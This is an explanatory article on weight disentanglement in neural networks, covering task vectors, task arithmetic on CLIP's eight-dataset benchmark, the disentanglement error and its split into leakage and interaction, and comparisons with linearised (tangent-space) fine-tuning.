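# Weight disentanglement in neural networks and the evidence for task-specific subspaces

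## Fine-tuning, task vectors and editing by adding or subtracting weights

A trained neural network is weight-disentangled to the degree that separate changes to its weights alter its behaviour on separate kinds of input. This lets an engineer add or remove one change without disturbing the effects of the others. Researchers were already editing image and language models by adding and subtracting whole sets of weights, and this worked better than the theory of the time could explain. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) introduced the concept of weight disentanglement to explain why.

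### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. The output also depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The network is usually written as $f(x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the weights. The weights stay fixed from one input to the next, but the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to the output, change with the input.

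A toy network with two input numbers and three weights has both ingredients:

$$f(x; \theta) = w_3 \cdot \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$$

The network multiplies the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the products, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by $w_3$. Its only activation is $\max(0, w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$. Real networks stack many layers of roughly this pattern and have millions or billions of weights.

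Training sets a network's weights by gradient descent, which measures the error of the output on many examples and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Pre-training does this on a broad collection of data and produces weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ and continues training on a narrower dataset, such as pictures of traffic signs, to produce new weights $\theta^*$.

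### Task vectors and the three operations

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working directly with the difference between the two sets of weights:

$$\tau = \theta^* - \theta_0$$

The task vector has one entry for every weight in the network, giving the size and direction of the change fine-tuning made to that weight. Ilharco and colleagues defined three operations on task vectors, together called task arithmetic.

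Adding task vectors produces one model for several tasks, with weights $\theta_0 + \alpha(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots)$. Ilharco and colleagues chose the single coefficient $\alpha$ by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on held-out data, and found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. With one vector and $\alpha = 1$, the result is the fine-tuned model.

Negation subtracts the task vector. The resulting weights, $\theta_0 - \alpha\tau$, should make the model worse at the task and leave its other abilities roughly unchanged.

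Researchers can combine task vectors by analogy when a task lacks training data. If task A is to B as C is to D, then $\tau_C + (\tau_B - \tau_A)$ can stand in for the missing $\tau_D$. Ilharco and colleagues applied this to classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with sentiment labels only from Amazon reviews. They took the vector from fine-tuning on the labelled Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. With the base-sized version of T5, a language model from Google, the resulting model classified 93.0% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 92.3% for fine-tuning on Amazon labels alone and 93.4% for fine-tuning on Yelp labels.

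The toy network makes the bookkeeping concrete. The numbers below are invented.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights $\theta_0$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| After fine-tuning on task A | 0.9 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| After fine-tuning on task B | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| Task vector $\tau_A$ | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector $\tau_B$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Addition, $\theta_0 + \tau_A + \tau_B$ | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
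| Negation, $\theta_0 - \tau_A$ | 0.1 | −1.0 | 2.2 |

Only task A changed $w_1$ and only task B changed $w_2$, so the sum keeps both fine-tuned values exactly. The two tasks moved $w_3$ in opposite directions, and the sum gives 1.9, which matches neither fine-tuned model. Such mismatches are one source of interference, which is any change to one task's behaviour caused by another task's vector. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $(0.7, -0.7, 1.95)$, the average of the two fine-tuned models.

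The arithmetic works entry by entry, so the networks must have the same architecture. In all of Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, the models also started from the same pre-trained weights.

### CLIP and the eight-dataset benchmark

Much of the evidence about task vectors comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for an image and its own text more similar than those for mismatched pairs. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each label, using a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the caption whose list is closest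 to the image's.

This kind of classification needs no examples from the dataset in question, but its accuracy varies between datasets. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Radford and colleagues found it weak on specialised material such as satellite images and German traffic signs. Fine-tuning can improve accuracy a lot on such material.

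CLIP also suits task arithmetic because the labels enter through the text encoder, so a new dataset does not require a new output layer. Ilharco and colleagues froze the output layer that the text encoder supplies and fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on each of eight datasets. Every task vector therefore covers the same parameters, and all of them can be added together. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/32 before and after fine-tuning on each dataset. Of the three CLIP versions in the benchmark, ViT-B/32 needs the least compute to run. The class counts come from *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026).

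| Dataset | Images | Classes | Pre-trained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Car models | 196 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| DTD | Textures | 47 | 44.1 | 78.7 |
| SUN397 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 397 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 10 | 45.9 | 98.6 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32.5 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 48.7 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | Digits in photographs of house numbers | 10 | 31.5 | 97.2 |
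| RESISC45 | Aerial scenes | 45 | 60.7 | 95.0 |

The other two versions are ViT-B/16, which cuts each image into smaller patches, and ViT-L/14, which is a larger network.

The benchmark tests addition and negation. For addition, the experimenter adds all eight vectors to the pre-trained model and averages its accuracy over the eight datasets. For negation, the experimenter subtracts one vector and records how far accuracy falls on the matching dataset. The edited model must also keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, the control dataset, which rules out edits that damage the network as a whole. On ViT-L/14, negation cut average accuracy on the target datasets from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Ilharco and colleagues also used negation to reduce toxic text from a language model.

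Absolute accuracy is the share of test images that the edited model labels correctly. It mixes up two things, the harm done by combining vectors and the difficulty of the datasets, since even a specialist gets only 75.1% on SUN397. Normalised accuracy removes the second by dividing the edited model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone, and then averaging over the $T$ tasks:

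$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{acc}_t(\theta_0 + \alpha\sum_{s}\tau_s)}{\text{acc}_t(\theta_0 + \tau_t)}$$

A score of 100% means that the single edited model is, on average, as good as eight separate specialist models. Based on the accuracies in the table above, ViT-B/32 already scores about 55% without any editing, so reading a score as if the scale started at zero overstates the benefit of editing.

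### How well addition worked

In the original experiments, adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With all eight vectors available, the best edited model kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues also trained one model on all eight datasets together, and it reached 99.4%, so the network could learn all eight tasks and the shortfall came from how the vectors were combined. They also downloaded six T5 language models that other people had fine-tuned for tasks as different as summarising news and classifying film reviews. Adding these models' vectors two at a time kept 96.7% of the specialists' performance on average, with more variation from pair to pair.

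The original paper's graph of normalised accuracy against the number of vectors is easy to misread. The curve rises, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the average covers all eight tasks, including those whose vectors are not yet in the sum, so the rise reflects wider coverage. When Ilharco and colleagues averaged over only the tasks in each sum, the gap to the specialists widened as the number of vectors grew. This second comparison is the relevant one for disentanglement, and it shows interference building up.

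Model size also matters a good deal. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reran the eight-task sum, normalised accuracy was 88.8% on ViT-L/14, 80.0% on ViT-B/16 and 76.5% on ViT-B/32. Accuracy started at about 55%, so addition on ViT-B/32 gave roughly half the improvement that separate fine-tuning gives.

Plain addition is now mainly a baseline. Cho and Jang (2026), in *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank*, went back to the original fine-tuned models and applied a newer method to them. It splits each layer's weight change into directions ranked by how much they contribute, and keeps more directions for tasks whose change is spread over many of them. The absolute accuracies, averaged over the eight datasets, were these:

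| Model | Pre-trained (%) | Plain addition (%) | Cho and Jang's method (%) | Separate specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.3 | 70.5 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.5 | 74.6 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.7 | 84.6 | 94.3 | 94.2 |

On the largest model, the gap to the specialists has closed, but it reopens with more tasks. In Cho and Jang's comparison on a second set of ViT-B/32 models, plain addition reaches a normalised accuracy of 76.6% for eight tasks and 66.8% for twenty, while the newer method reaches 93.9% and 88.4%.

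A method that improves on plain addition for these image datasets can also do worse than it on language models. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, removed from each task vector the directions that the other tasks' vectors use most. This raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 75.23% with plain addition to 89.45%, but the same procedure did worse than plain addition on the language model RoBERTa-large.

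Better coefficients cannot make up the difference. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-task sum on ViT-B/32 further by gradient descent on a small amount of held-out data, which raised accuracy by 17.66 points. They then separated the part of the weight change that different coefficients could have produced from the rest. That part alone changed accuracy by −0.04 points, so the whole gain depended on leaving the space that the task vectors span. A good part of the gain may be fresh learning rather than repaired interference, because gradient descent on the same data from the pre-trained model, with no task vectors, also beat plain addition with tuned coefficients.

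### Why addition has no guarantee

The toy network shows that adding weight changes together does not always add their effects on behaviour. For the input $x = (1, 1)$, the pre-trained network computes an inner sum of $0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5$, replaces it with zero and outputs 0. Adding $\tau_A$ alone raises the inner sum to −0.1, but the output stays 0. Adding $\tau_B$ alone gives an output of $0.1 \times 2.1 = 0.21$. Adding both gives $0.5 \times 1.9 = 0.95$, more than four times the 0.21 obtained by summing their separate effects.

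The surplus has two causes. The cut-off at zero hid the effect of $\tau_A$ until $\tau_B$ pushed the inner sum past the threshold, and the output multiplies weights together, so changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. The discrepancy also depends on the input. For $x = (1, 0)$, the separate changes in output are 0.62 and 0.05, which add up to 0.67, and the joint change is only slightly larger, at 0.71.

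Large networks contain both features in every layer, but Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two task vectors with $\alpha = 0.5$ performed nearly the same as averaging the outputs of the two fine-tuned models. Across pairs, the accuracies of the two procedures had a correlation of 0.99. The procedures could match in accuracy and still give different outputs on individual images, but this result would be unlikely if the weight changes interacted as freely as they do in the toy example.

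According to *Model Merging* (2026), a rigorous account of why task arithmetic works "has remained elusive" despite the method's wide use. The paper's partial explanation is that a task vector approximates the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement at $\theta_0$. The approximation is closest after a single pass through the fine-tuning data. This fits the finding by Ilharco and colleagues that adding task vectors worked better when the models had been fine-tuned at low learning rates, that is, in small steps. Small changes from $\theta_0$ seem to combine better than large ones. But eight small changes can still interfere if they all affect the same inputs, and nothing in the arithmetic prevents the traffic-sign vector from changing how the network processes a satellite image. If each vector mostly preserves the network's behavior on the other tasks' inputs, the reason has to lie in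 the pre-trained network or in the way fine-tuning changes it.

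## What weight disentanglement means and how it is measured

An engineer can add both the traffic-sign vector and the satellite vector to a network's weights without interference if neither changes the network's outputs on the other's images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues expressed this idea as an exact condition on a network's outputs and defined an error score that measures how far a real network is from meeting it.

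### The definition

Each task $t$ has a support $\mathcal{D}_t$, the set of inputs that belong to it, such as all pictures of traffic signs. The definition assumes that no input belongs to two supports. A network $f$ is weight disentangled with respect to the task vectors $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_T$ and their supports if its output splits into local parts:

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x;\, \alpha_t \tau_t) + g_0(x)$$

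Each part $g_t$ must be zero for inputs outside $\mathcal{D}_t$, and the remainder $g_0$ must be zero for inputs inside any of the supports.

For a picture of a traffic sign, every part is zero except the traffic-sign part, which depends only on the traffic-sign vector. For a picture that belongs to none of the tasks, only $g_0$ is left, and because it contains no task vector, editing with task vectors cannot change the output. For inputs from task $t$, $g_t$ is the network's whole output, not just the change from the pre-trained network's output. The parts can depend on the weights in any way, so a disentangled network need not be linear in its weights.

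Whether a model satisfies weight disentanglement depends on its starting weights, the task vectors, the task supports and the coefficients. For example, CLIP could satisfy it for cars and textures with coefficients up to 0.5, but violate it for the same pair at 2 or for another pair at 0.5.

### Why it is equivalent to task arithmetic

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also wrote down what task arithmetic would have to achieve to work perfectly:

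$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s \tau_s\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_t \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in no support} \end{cases}$$

The edited model behaves on each task's inputs as if only that task's vector had been added, and it behaves like the pre-trained model on inputs outside every task. This property is provably equivalent to weight disentanglement.

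Suppose the task-arithmetic property holds. Let $g_t$ equal $f(x; \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t)$ on $\mathcal{D}_t$ and zero elsewhere, and let $g_0$ equal $f(x; \theta_0)$ outside all the supports and zero inside them. Because the supports do not overlap, at most one of these functions is non-zero for any input, so their sum equals $f(x; \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t)$ both inside and outside the supports.

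Now suppose the split into local parts holds, and take an input $x$ in $\mathcal{D}_t$. The other parts vanish at $x$, so the edited output equals $g_t(x; \alpha_t \tau_t)$ whatever the other coefficients are. Setting those coefficients to zero gives $f(x; \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) = g_t(x; \alpha_t \tau_t)$, so the model edited with all the task vectors and the model edited with only $\tau_t$ have the same output at $x$. For an input outside all the supports, the output is $g_0(x)$ for every choice of coefficients, so it equals $f(x; \theta_0)$, the output when all coefficients are zero. This half of the proof requires zero to be an allowed coefficient.

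The proof also shows why the tasks' supports must be disjoint. If an image belonged to two tasks, the edited model would have to match the outputs of both single-task models on it, which is impossible when those outputs differ.

### The disentanglement error

No real network meets the condition exactly. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the shortfall with the disentanglement error:

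$$\xi(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_1}\big[\text{dist}(f_1(x),\, f_{12}(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_2}\big[\text{dist}(f_2(x),\, f_{12}(x))\big]$$

Here $f_1$ is the network with only $\alpha_1\tau_1$ added to its starting weights, $f_2$ is the network with only $\alpha_2\tau_2$ added, and $f_{12}$ is the network with both added. The distribution of inputs for task $t$ is $\mu_t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_t}$ is the average over inputs drawn from it. The function dist measures how far apart the outputs are between the model that contains only task $t$'s vector and the model that contains both tasks' vectors. For classifiers, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues set dist to 1 if the two models choose different labels and 0 otherwise. Each task then contributes the fraction of its inputs on which adding the other task's vector changes the predicted label, so $\xi$ ranges from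 0 to 2. Unlabelled images are enough to compute $\xi$ because it doesn't depend on the correct labels.

For ViT-B/32, they computed $\xi$ on a 20 × 20 grid with both coefficients running from −3 to 3, using 2,048 random test images from each dataset, enough to estimate each task's share to within about two percentage points. They plotted the results as heatmaps with one coefficient on each axis, the pre-trained model in the centre and light colours for low error. In the example pairs, a light region surrounds the centre, and the error rises once the coefficients exceed 1. This is consistent with the earlier finding that addition works best with coefficients well below 1.

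At the centre of the map, $(0, 0)$, the error is zero for any network because all the models being compared are the pre-trained model. Near the centre, the error is usually low because very small edits to the weights rarely change a label. The evidence for weight disentanglement is therefore how far the light region extends from the centre.

Later papers used the same formula. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) drew the same maps for ViT-B/16 networks with several kinds of pre-training and found low error around the starting weights in all of them. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports errors close to zero along the diagonal, where the two coefficients are equal. The diagonal matters most in practice because engineers usually give all the vectors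 the same coefficient.

### Leakage and interaction

A network with two weights is small enough to show by hand why the error grows:

$$f(x; \theta) = \theta_1\, a(x) + \theta_2\, b(x) + c\, \theta_1 \theta_2$$

The functions $a$ and $b$ measure two features of the input, and $c$ sets the strength of the product term. The starting weights are $\theta_0 = (0, 0)$, task A's vector is $(1, 0)$ and task B's is $(0, 1)$, so the new weights are $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$. On task A's inputs, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. On task B's inputs, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$. Let $c = 0.5$, and let dist be the absolute difference between outputs.

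With both coefficients at 0.3, the model with only task A's vector outputs 0.3 on task A. The model with both vectors outputs $0.3 + 0.03 + 0.045 = 0.375$, a difference of 0.075. Task B gives the same difference by symmetry, so $\xi = 2 \times 0.075 = 0.15$. With both coefficients at 1, the two outputs are 1 and 1.6, so $\xi = 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. The error grows eightfold when the coefficients grow a little more than threefold.

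Part of this error is leakage, the effect that one task's vector has by itself on the other task's inputs. On task A, leakage is $0.1\alpha_2$, because task A's inputs contain a little of the feature that task B's vector acts on. The rest is interaction, the extra change that appears only when both vectors are present. Here it is $0.5\alpha_1\alpha_2$ on each task. The table gives totals over both tasks.

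| Both coefficients | Leakage | Interaction | Total error $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 4.40 |

The same split works for any network. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, give it as an exact identity for the loss, the error that training reduces, and the same algebra applies to outputs. For an input from task 1, let $f_{12}$ be the output with both vectors, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the outputs with one vector each, and $f_0$ the pre-trained output. Then:

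$$f_{12} - f_1 = \underbrace{(f_2 - f_0)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{(f_{12} - f_1 - f_2 + f_0)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The left-hand side is the difference that $\xi$ measures on task 1.

Ji and colleagues also show that, for a smooth loss, the interaction is at most a constant times the product of the sizes of the two edits. Halving both coefficients cuts this bound to a quarter. It only halves the leakage from a small edit, and it also halves the effect the engineer wants, so leakage stays at about the same proportion of that effect (10% in the toy network). Using smaller coefficients is therefore a good way to reduce interaction, but it does little to reduce leakage relative to the intended effect.

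Leakage can ruin a combination even when the edits don't interact. Ji and colleagues constructed two such edits, each of which improves its own task by $\varepsilon$ and worsens the other by $2\varepsilon$. Adding both leaves each task worse by $\varepsilon$ than before editing, however small $\varepsilon$ is. *AdaRank* (2025) split task vectors from real networks into separate directions and measured the interaction between pairs of directions from different tasks. The interaction was strongest when both directions were among the largest in their vectors, mainly because the interaction term grows with the product of their sizes.

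The heatmaps show the combined error from leakage and interaction. Where one coefficient is zero, the model contains only one vector, so all the error is leakage. Elsewhere, the two effects can cancel. In the toy network with both coefficients at −0.2, leakage is −0.02 and interaction is +0.02 on each task, so $\xi$ is zero even though each vector affects the other's task. A wide region of low values is therefore much better evidence of disentanglement than a single low value, because the effects are unlikely to cancel across a whole region by coincidence.

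Some newer measures isolate the interaction between task vectors. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) subtract each vector's own effect before comparing a language model's outputs. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) applies the four-term difference to the activations in every layer. With $c = 0$, the toy network would score zero on such a measure but still have a disentanglement error of 0.2 when both coefficients are 1.

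### What the error leaves out

The disentanglement error $\xi$ depends strongly on the choice of dist. Suppose the toy network answers "yes" when its output is above 0.5, and dist counts only changed answers. With coefficients of 0.3, the outputs 0.3 and 0.375 both mean "no", so $\xi = 0$. At 0.4, the outputs are 0.4 and 0.52 on each task, so the answers differ and $\xi$ jumps to its maximum of 2. At 1, both outputs mean "yes" and $\xi$ returns to 0, even though the outputs are further apart than before. Averaging over thousands of images smooths out these jumps, but a label-based error still misses changes that don't cross the decision boundary. The error also depends on where it is measured. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports an error that stays fairly small even for coefficients above 1, unlike the error on the downstream tasks, and attributes this to the limits of the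 classification head, the network's output layer.

The disentanglement error also covers only half of the definition. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separates the condition on the tasks' own inputs from the condition on all other inputs. The error averages only over inputs from the two tasks, so an edit could score zero and still ruin the network's performance on all other inputs. The ImageNet control in the negation benchmark guards against some of this damage.

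Testing tasks in pairs is also not enough to show that a larger set is disentangled. If a network's output contained a term proportional to the product of three weight changes, each from a different task's vector, that term would be zero for every pair of vectors and appear only when all three were present. Clean heatmaps for all 28 pairs in the eight-dataset benchmark would therefore leave the sum of all eight vectors untested. Liu and colleagues argue that results for pairs extend to larger sums, but their argument relies on treating the network as linear in its weights.

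Finally, $\xi$ counts helpful changes as errors. If the house-number vector corrected some of the handwriting specialist's mistakes, the error would go up.

### Hard cases for the definition

A task vector made entirely of zeros satisfies the definition, since adding it changes nothing. A claim of disentanglement therefore means little unless the vectors also change the model in a useful way. A similar case arose in experiments by Hazimeh and colleagues, who trained a separate output layer for each task before fine-tuning the rest of the network. For a network pre-trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, the best coefficient for adding the eight task vectors was 0. The resulting model was just the pre-trained network with its eight output layers, yet its normalised accuracy was 90.9%.

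A disentangled model can also be bad at its tasks, because the definition compares it with its own specialists and doesn't require them to be accurate. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to fine-tuning that raised the normalised accuracy of the eight-task sum on ViT-B/32 from 77.56% to 93.93%, but raised absolute accuracy only from 70.32% to 73.41%. Dividing the absolute figures by the normalised ones suggests that the specialists' average accuracy fell from about 91% to about 78%. Most of the gain in normalised accuracy would then come from weaker specialists rather than a better combined model.

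The definition refers to regions of inputs and does not restrict which weights each task vector changes. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) instead summarises it as task vectors acting on non-overlapping regions of parameter space. However, task vectors can change the same weights in a perfectly disentangled network. For example, suppose a network's starting weights are zero and its output is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ on task A, $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ on task B and zero elsewhere. The task vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ both change both weights, but the first affects only the output on task A and the second only the output on task B.

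Weight disentanglement describes how a network's outputs respond when its weights change, and its definition does not constrain activations. Feature disentanglement, an older idea, means that a single network with fixed weights represents separate properties of its input, such as an object's shape and colour, along separate directions in its activations. A network could represent shape and colour separately and still have a task vector that disturbs both.

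No image belongs to both MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains house numbers, so the pair satisfies the definition's assumption of disjoint inputs. But both tasks use the same ten labels, and the network may well recognise the curves of a 3 with the same weights in both. This makes them harder to disentangle than digits and satellite images. Disjoint inputs make the definition consistent, but they don't make it more likely to hold. Liu and colleagues explain that their guarantee of disentanglement no longer applies when two tasks rely on the same internal feature, because one task's vector then changes weights that affect the other task's output.

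The definition assumes that tasks have disjoint supports, so it does not directly apply to some behaviours, such as honesty and refusal. A language model should be honest in reply to any prompt, so the support of honesty is the set of all prompts and overlaps with the support of every other task. Harmful requests come up in chemistry, programming and finance, so the support of refusal overlaps with the supports of all these subjects.

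Sasaki and Sato get around this by redefining the input. They study direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. They treat the prompt and both responses as a single input, and the margin by which the model favours the better response as the output. Datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness then count as disjoint, because each triple belongs to the task for which annotators ranked it.

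This makes the formula usable, but it does not separate the behaviours. If the helpfulness and harmlessness annotators rank the same two responses in opposite orders, the two triples count as different inputs, but the margin on one is the negative of the margin on the other, so no edit can change one without changing the other. If the annotators agree, the same triple appears in both datasets and the supports overlap. In use, the model also receives only the prompt, with nothing to indicate which dataset it would belong to. Researchers can still measure leakage and interaction between such behaviours on chosen sets of prompts, but a low error then holds only for similar prompts.

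## Disentanglement compared with linear behaviour near the starting weights

Before weight disentanglement was offered as an explanation of task arithmetic, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022 that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network responds to the change almost linearly. In an exactly linear network, adding two task vectors changes every output by the sum of their separate effects, so addition would be unlikely to fail badly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this explanation on CLIP and rejected it, but found that task arithmetic worked better when they forced the network to be linear.

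### The first-order expansion and the neural tangent kernel

The linearised version of a network is its first-order expansion around the starting weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\, \theta_0 + \tau) = f(x;\, \theta_0) + \sum_i \tau_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}(x;\, \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight moves away from its starting value. The expansion multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the task vector and adds up the products, which is written $\tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$. The result is linear in the weights but not in the input image, because the gradient can depend nonlinearly on the image.

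In the three-weight toy network, the linear approximation is fairly close for one input but misses the change for another. For the input $(1, 0)$, the gradient at $\theta_0$ is $(2, 0, 0.5)$. The linearised output changes by 0.70 with $\tau_A$, by 0.05 with $\tau_B$ and by exactly their sum, 0.75, with both. The real changes are 0.62, 0.05 and 0.71. For the input $(1, 1)$, the cut-off holds the activation at zero, so the gradient is also zero. The linearised network therefore outputs 0 for any task vector, although the real output changes by 0.95 when $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are both added.

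The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients for two inputs:

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x';\, \theta_0)$$

A small training step on $x'$ moves the weights along the gradient for $x'$, which changes the output for $x$ in proportion to the kernel $k(x, x')$. After the linearised network has trained on examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its output is $f(x; \theta_0) + \sum_i \beta_i\, k(x_i, x)$, where training sets the numbers $\beta_i$. The kernel therefore determines how much training on satellite images can change the network's outputs for traffic signs.

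As a network's layers grow infinitely wide, the expansion becomes exact and stays exact throughout training. At realistic widths, it holds only while the weights stay close to $\theta_0$. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the weights' distance from $\theta_0$ when training with squared error. In ordinary fine-tuning, this limit grows in proportion to training time, so linear behaviour is not guaranteed. If the loss includes a penalty for moving away from $\theta_0$, the limit levels off and the fine-tuned model stays closer to its linearised counterpart, but too strong a penalty can make the model worse at the task.

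### Testing the linear explanation on CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models of three sizes in the ordinary way on each of the eight datasets. They then applied each task vector to the linearised network, a step called post-hoc linearisation. If fine-tuning had stayed where the network is approximately linear, the linearised model would have been about as accurate as the fine-tuned one on the vector's own task. The linearised models were clearly less accurate at all three sizes.

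This left open the possibility that the non-linear part of the network might matter for single tasks but play no role when vectors are combined. To test this, they ran the addition and negation benchmarks with the same vectors in the linearised network, choosing the best coefficient separately for each version. They also tried tangent-space fine-tuning, in which gradient descent trains the task vector inside the linearised network from the start, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

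| Model | Version | Addition (%) | Addition, normalised (%) | Target accuracy left after negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Real network | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | Post-hoc linearisation | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Real network | 75.5 | 80.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Post-hoc linearisation | 65.0 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
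| ViT-B/16 | Tangent-space fine-tuning | 81.3 | 86.0 | 11.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | Real network | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Post-hoc linearisation | 75.2 | 90.0 | 12.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Tangent-space fine-tuning | 88.5 | 93.5 | 7.9 |

On ViT-B/32, discarding the non-linear part of the network's behaviour cut the accuracy of task arithmetic from 71.4% to 57.1%, compared with 48.4% for the unedited model. The network therefore combines tasks partly through its non-linear behaviour. Weight disentanglement allows for this because it does not require linearity.

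Linearising nevertheless seemed to reduce interference. The linearised network's heatmaps showed a wider region of low disentanglement error, and negation removed more of the target task for a similar drop in ImageNet accuracy. Normalised accuracy also rose after post-hoc linearisation, but this is weak evidence. Dividing 57.1 by 0.819 suggests that the linearised specialists averaged only about 70%, so the unedited model was already close to them. By this rough estimate, the combined model kept about 40% of the specialists' improvement over the unedited model, compared with about half for the real network.

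Tangent-space fine-tuning is a fairer test than post-hoc linearisation because its single-task models are nearly as accurate as those from ordinary fine-tuning. By the same estimate, they kept about two-thirds of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, and the region of low disentanglement error was as wide as after post-hoc linearisation. This is good evidence that linear training helps, even though ordinary fine-tuning is not linear.

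The benefit of tangent-space fine-tuning for addition shrinks in larger models. Its lead over the real network in normalised accuracy falls from 8.9 points on ViT-B/32 to 6.0 on ViT-B/16 and 4.7 on ViT-L/14. A plausible reason is that a network with more weights can fit the same examples by changing each weight less, which keeps it closer to its linear approximation. The benefit for negation shows no such trend, measuring 13.1, 7.9 and 10.1 points on the same three models.

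Linear training can also reduce absolute accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition test on a ViT-B/16 pre-trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs, without captions. Tangent-space fine-tuning raised normalised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.1% but lowered absolute accuracy from 54.9% to 41.8%. The unedited network scored just 2.3%, so a high starting point cannot explain the better normalised figure. The vectors interfered less, but the linearised network had learned the individual tasks too poorly for this to raise absolute accuracy.

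### Why a linear network can still interfere

For an input $x$ from task 1, the expansion makes the difference between the model with both vectors and the model with only $\tau_1$ very simple:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2) - f_{\text{lin}}(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1) = \alpha_2\, \tau_2^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_0)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\tau_1$, so the vectors do not interact, and only the leakage of $\tau_2$ onto task 1 remains. It follows that a linearised network is weight disentangled if and only if this product is zero for every pair of tasks, which Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) state as a lemma in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging*.

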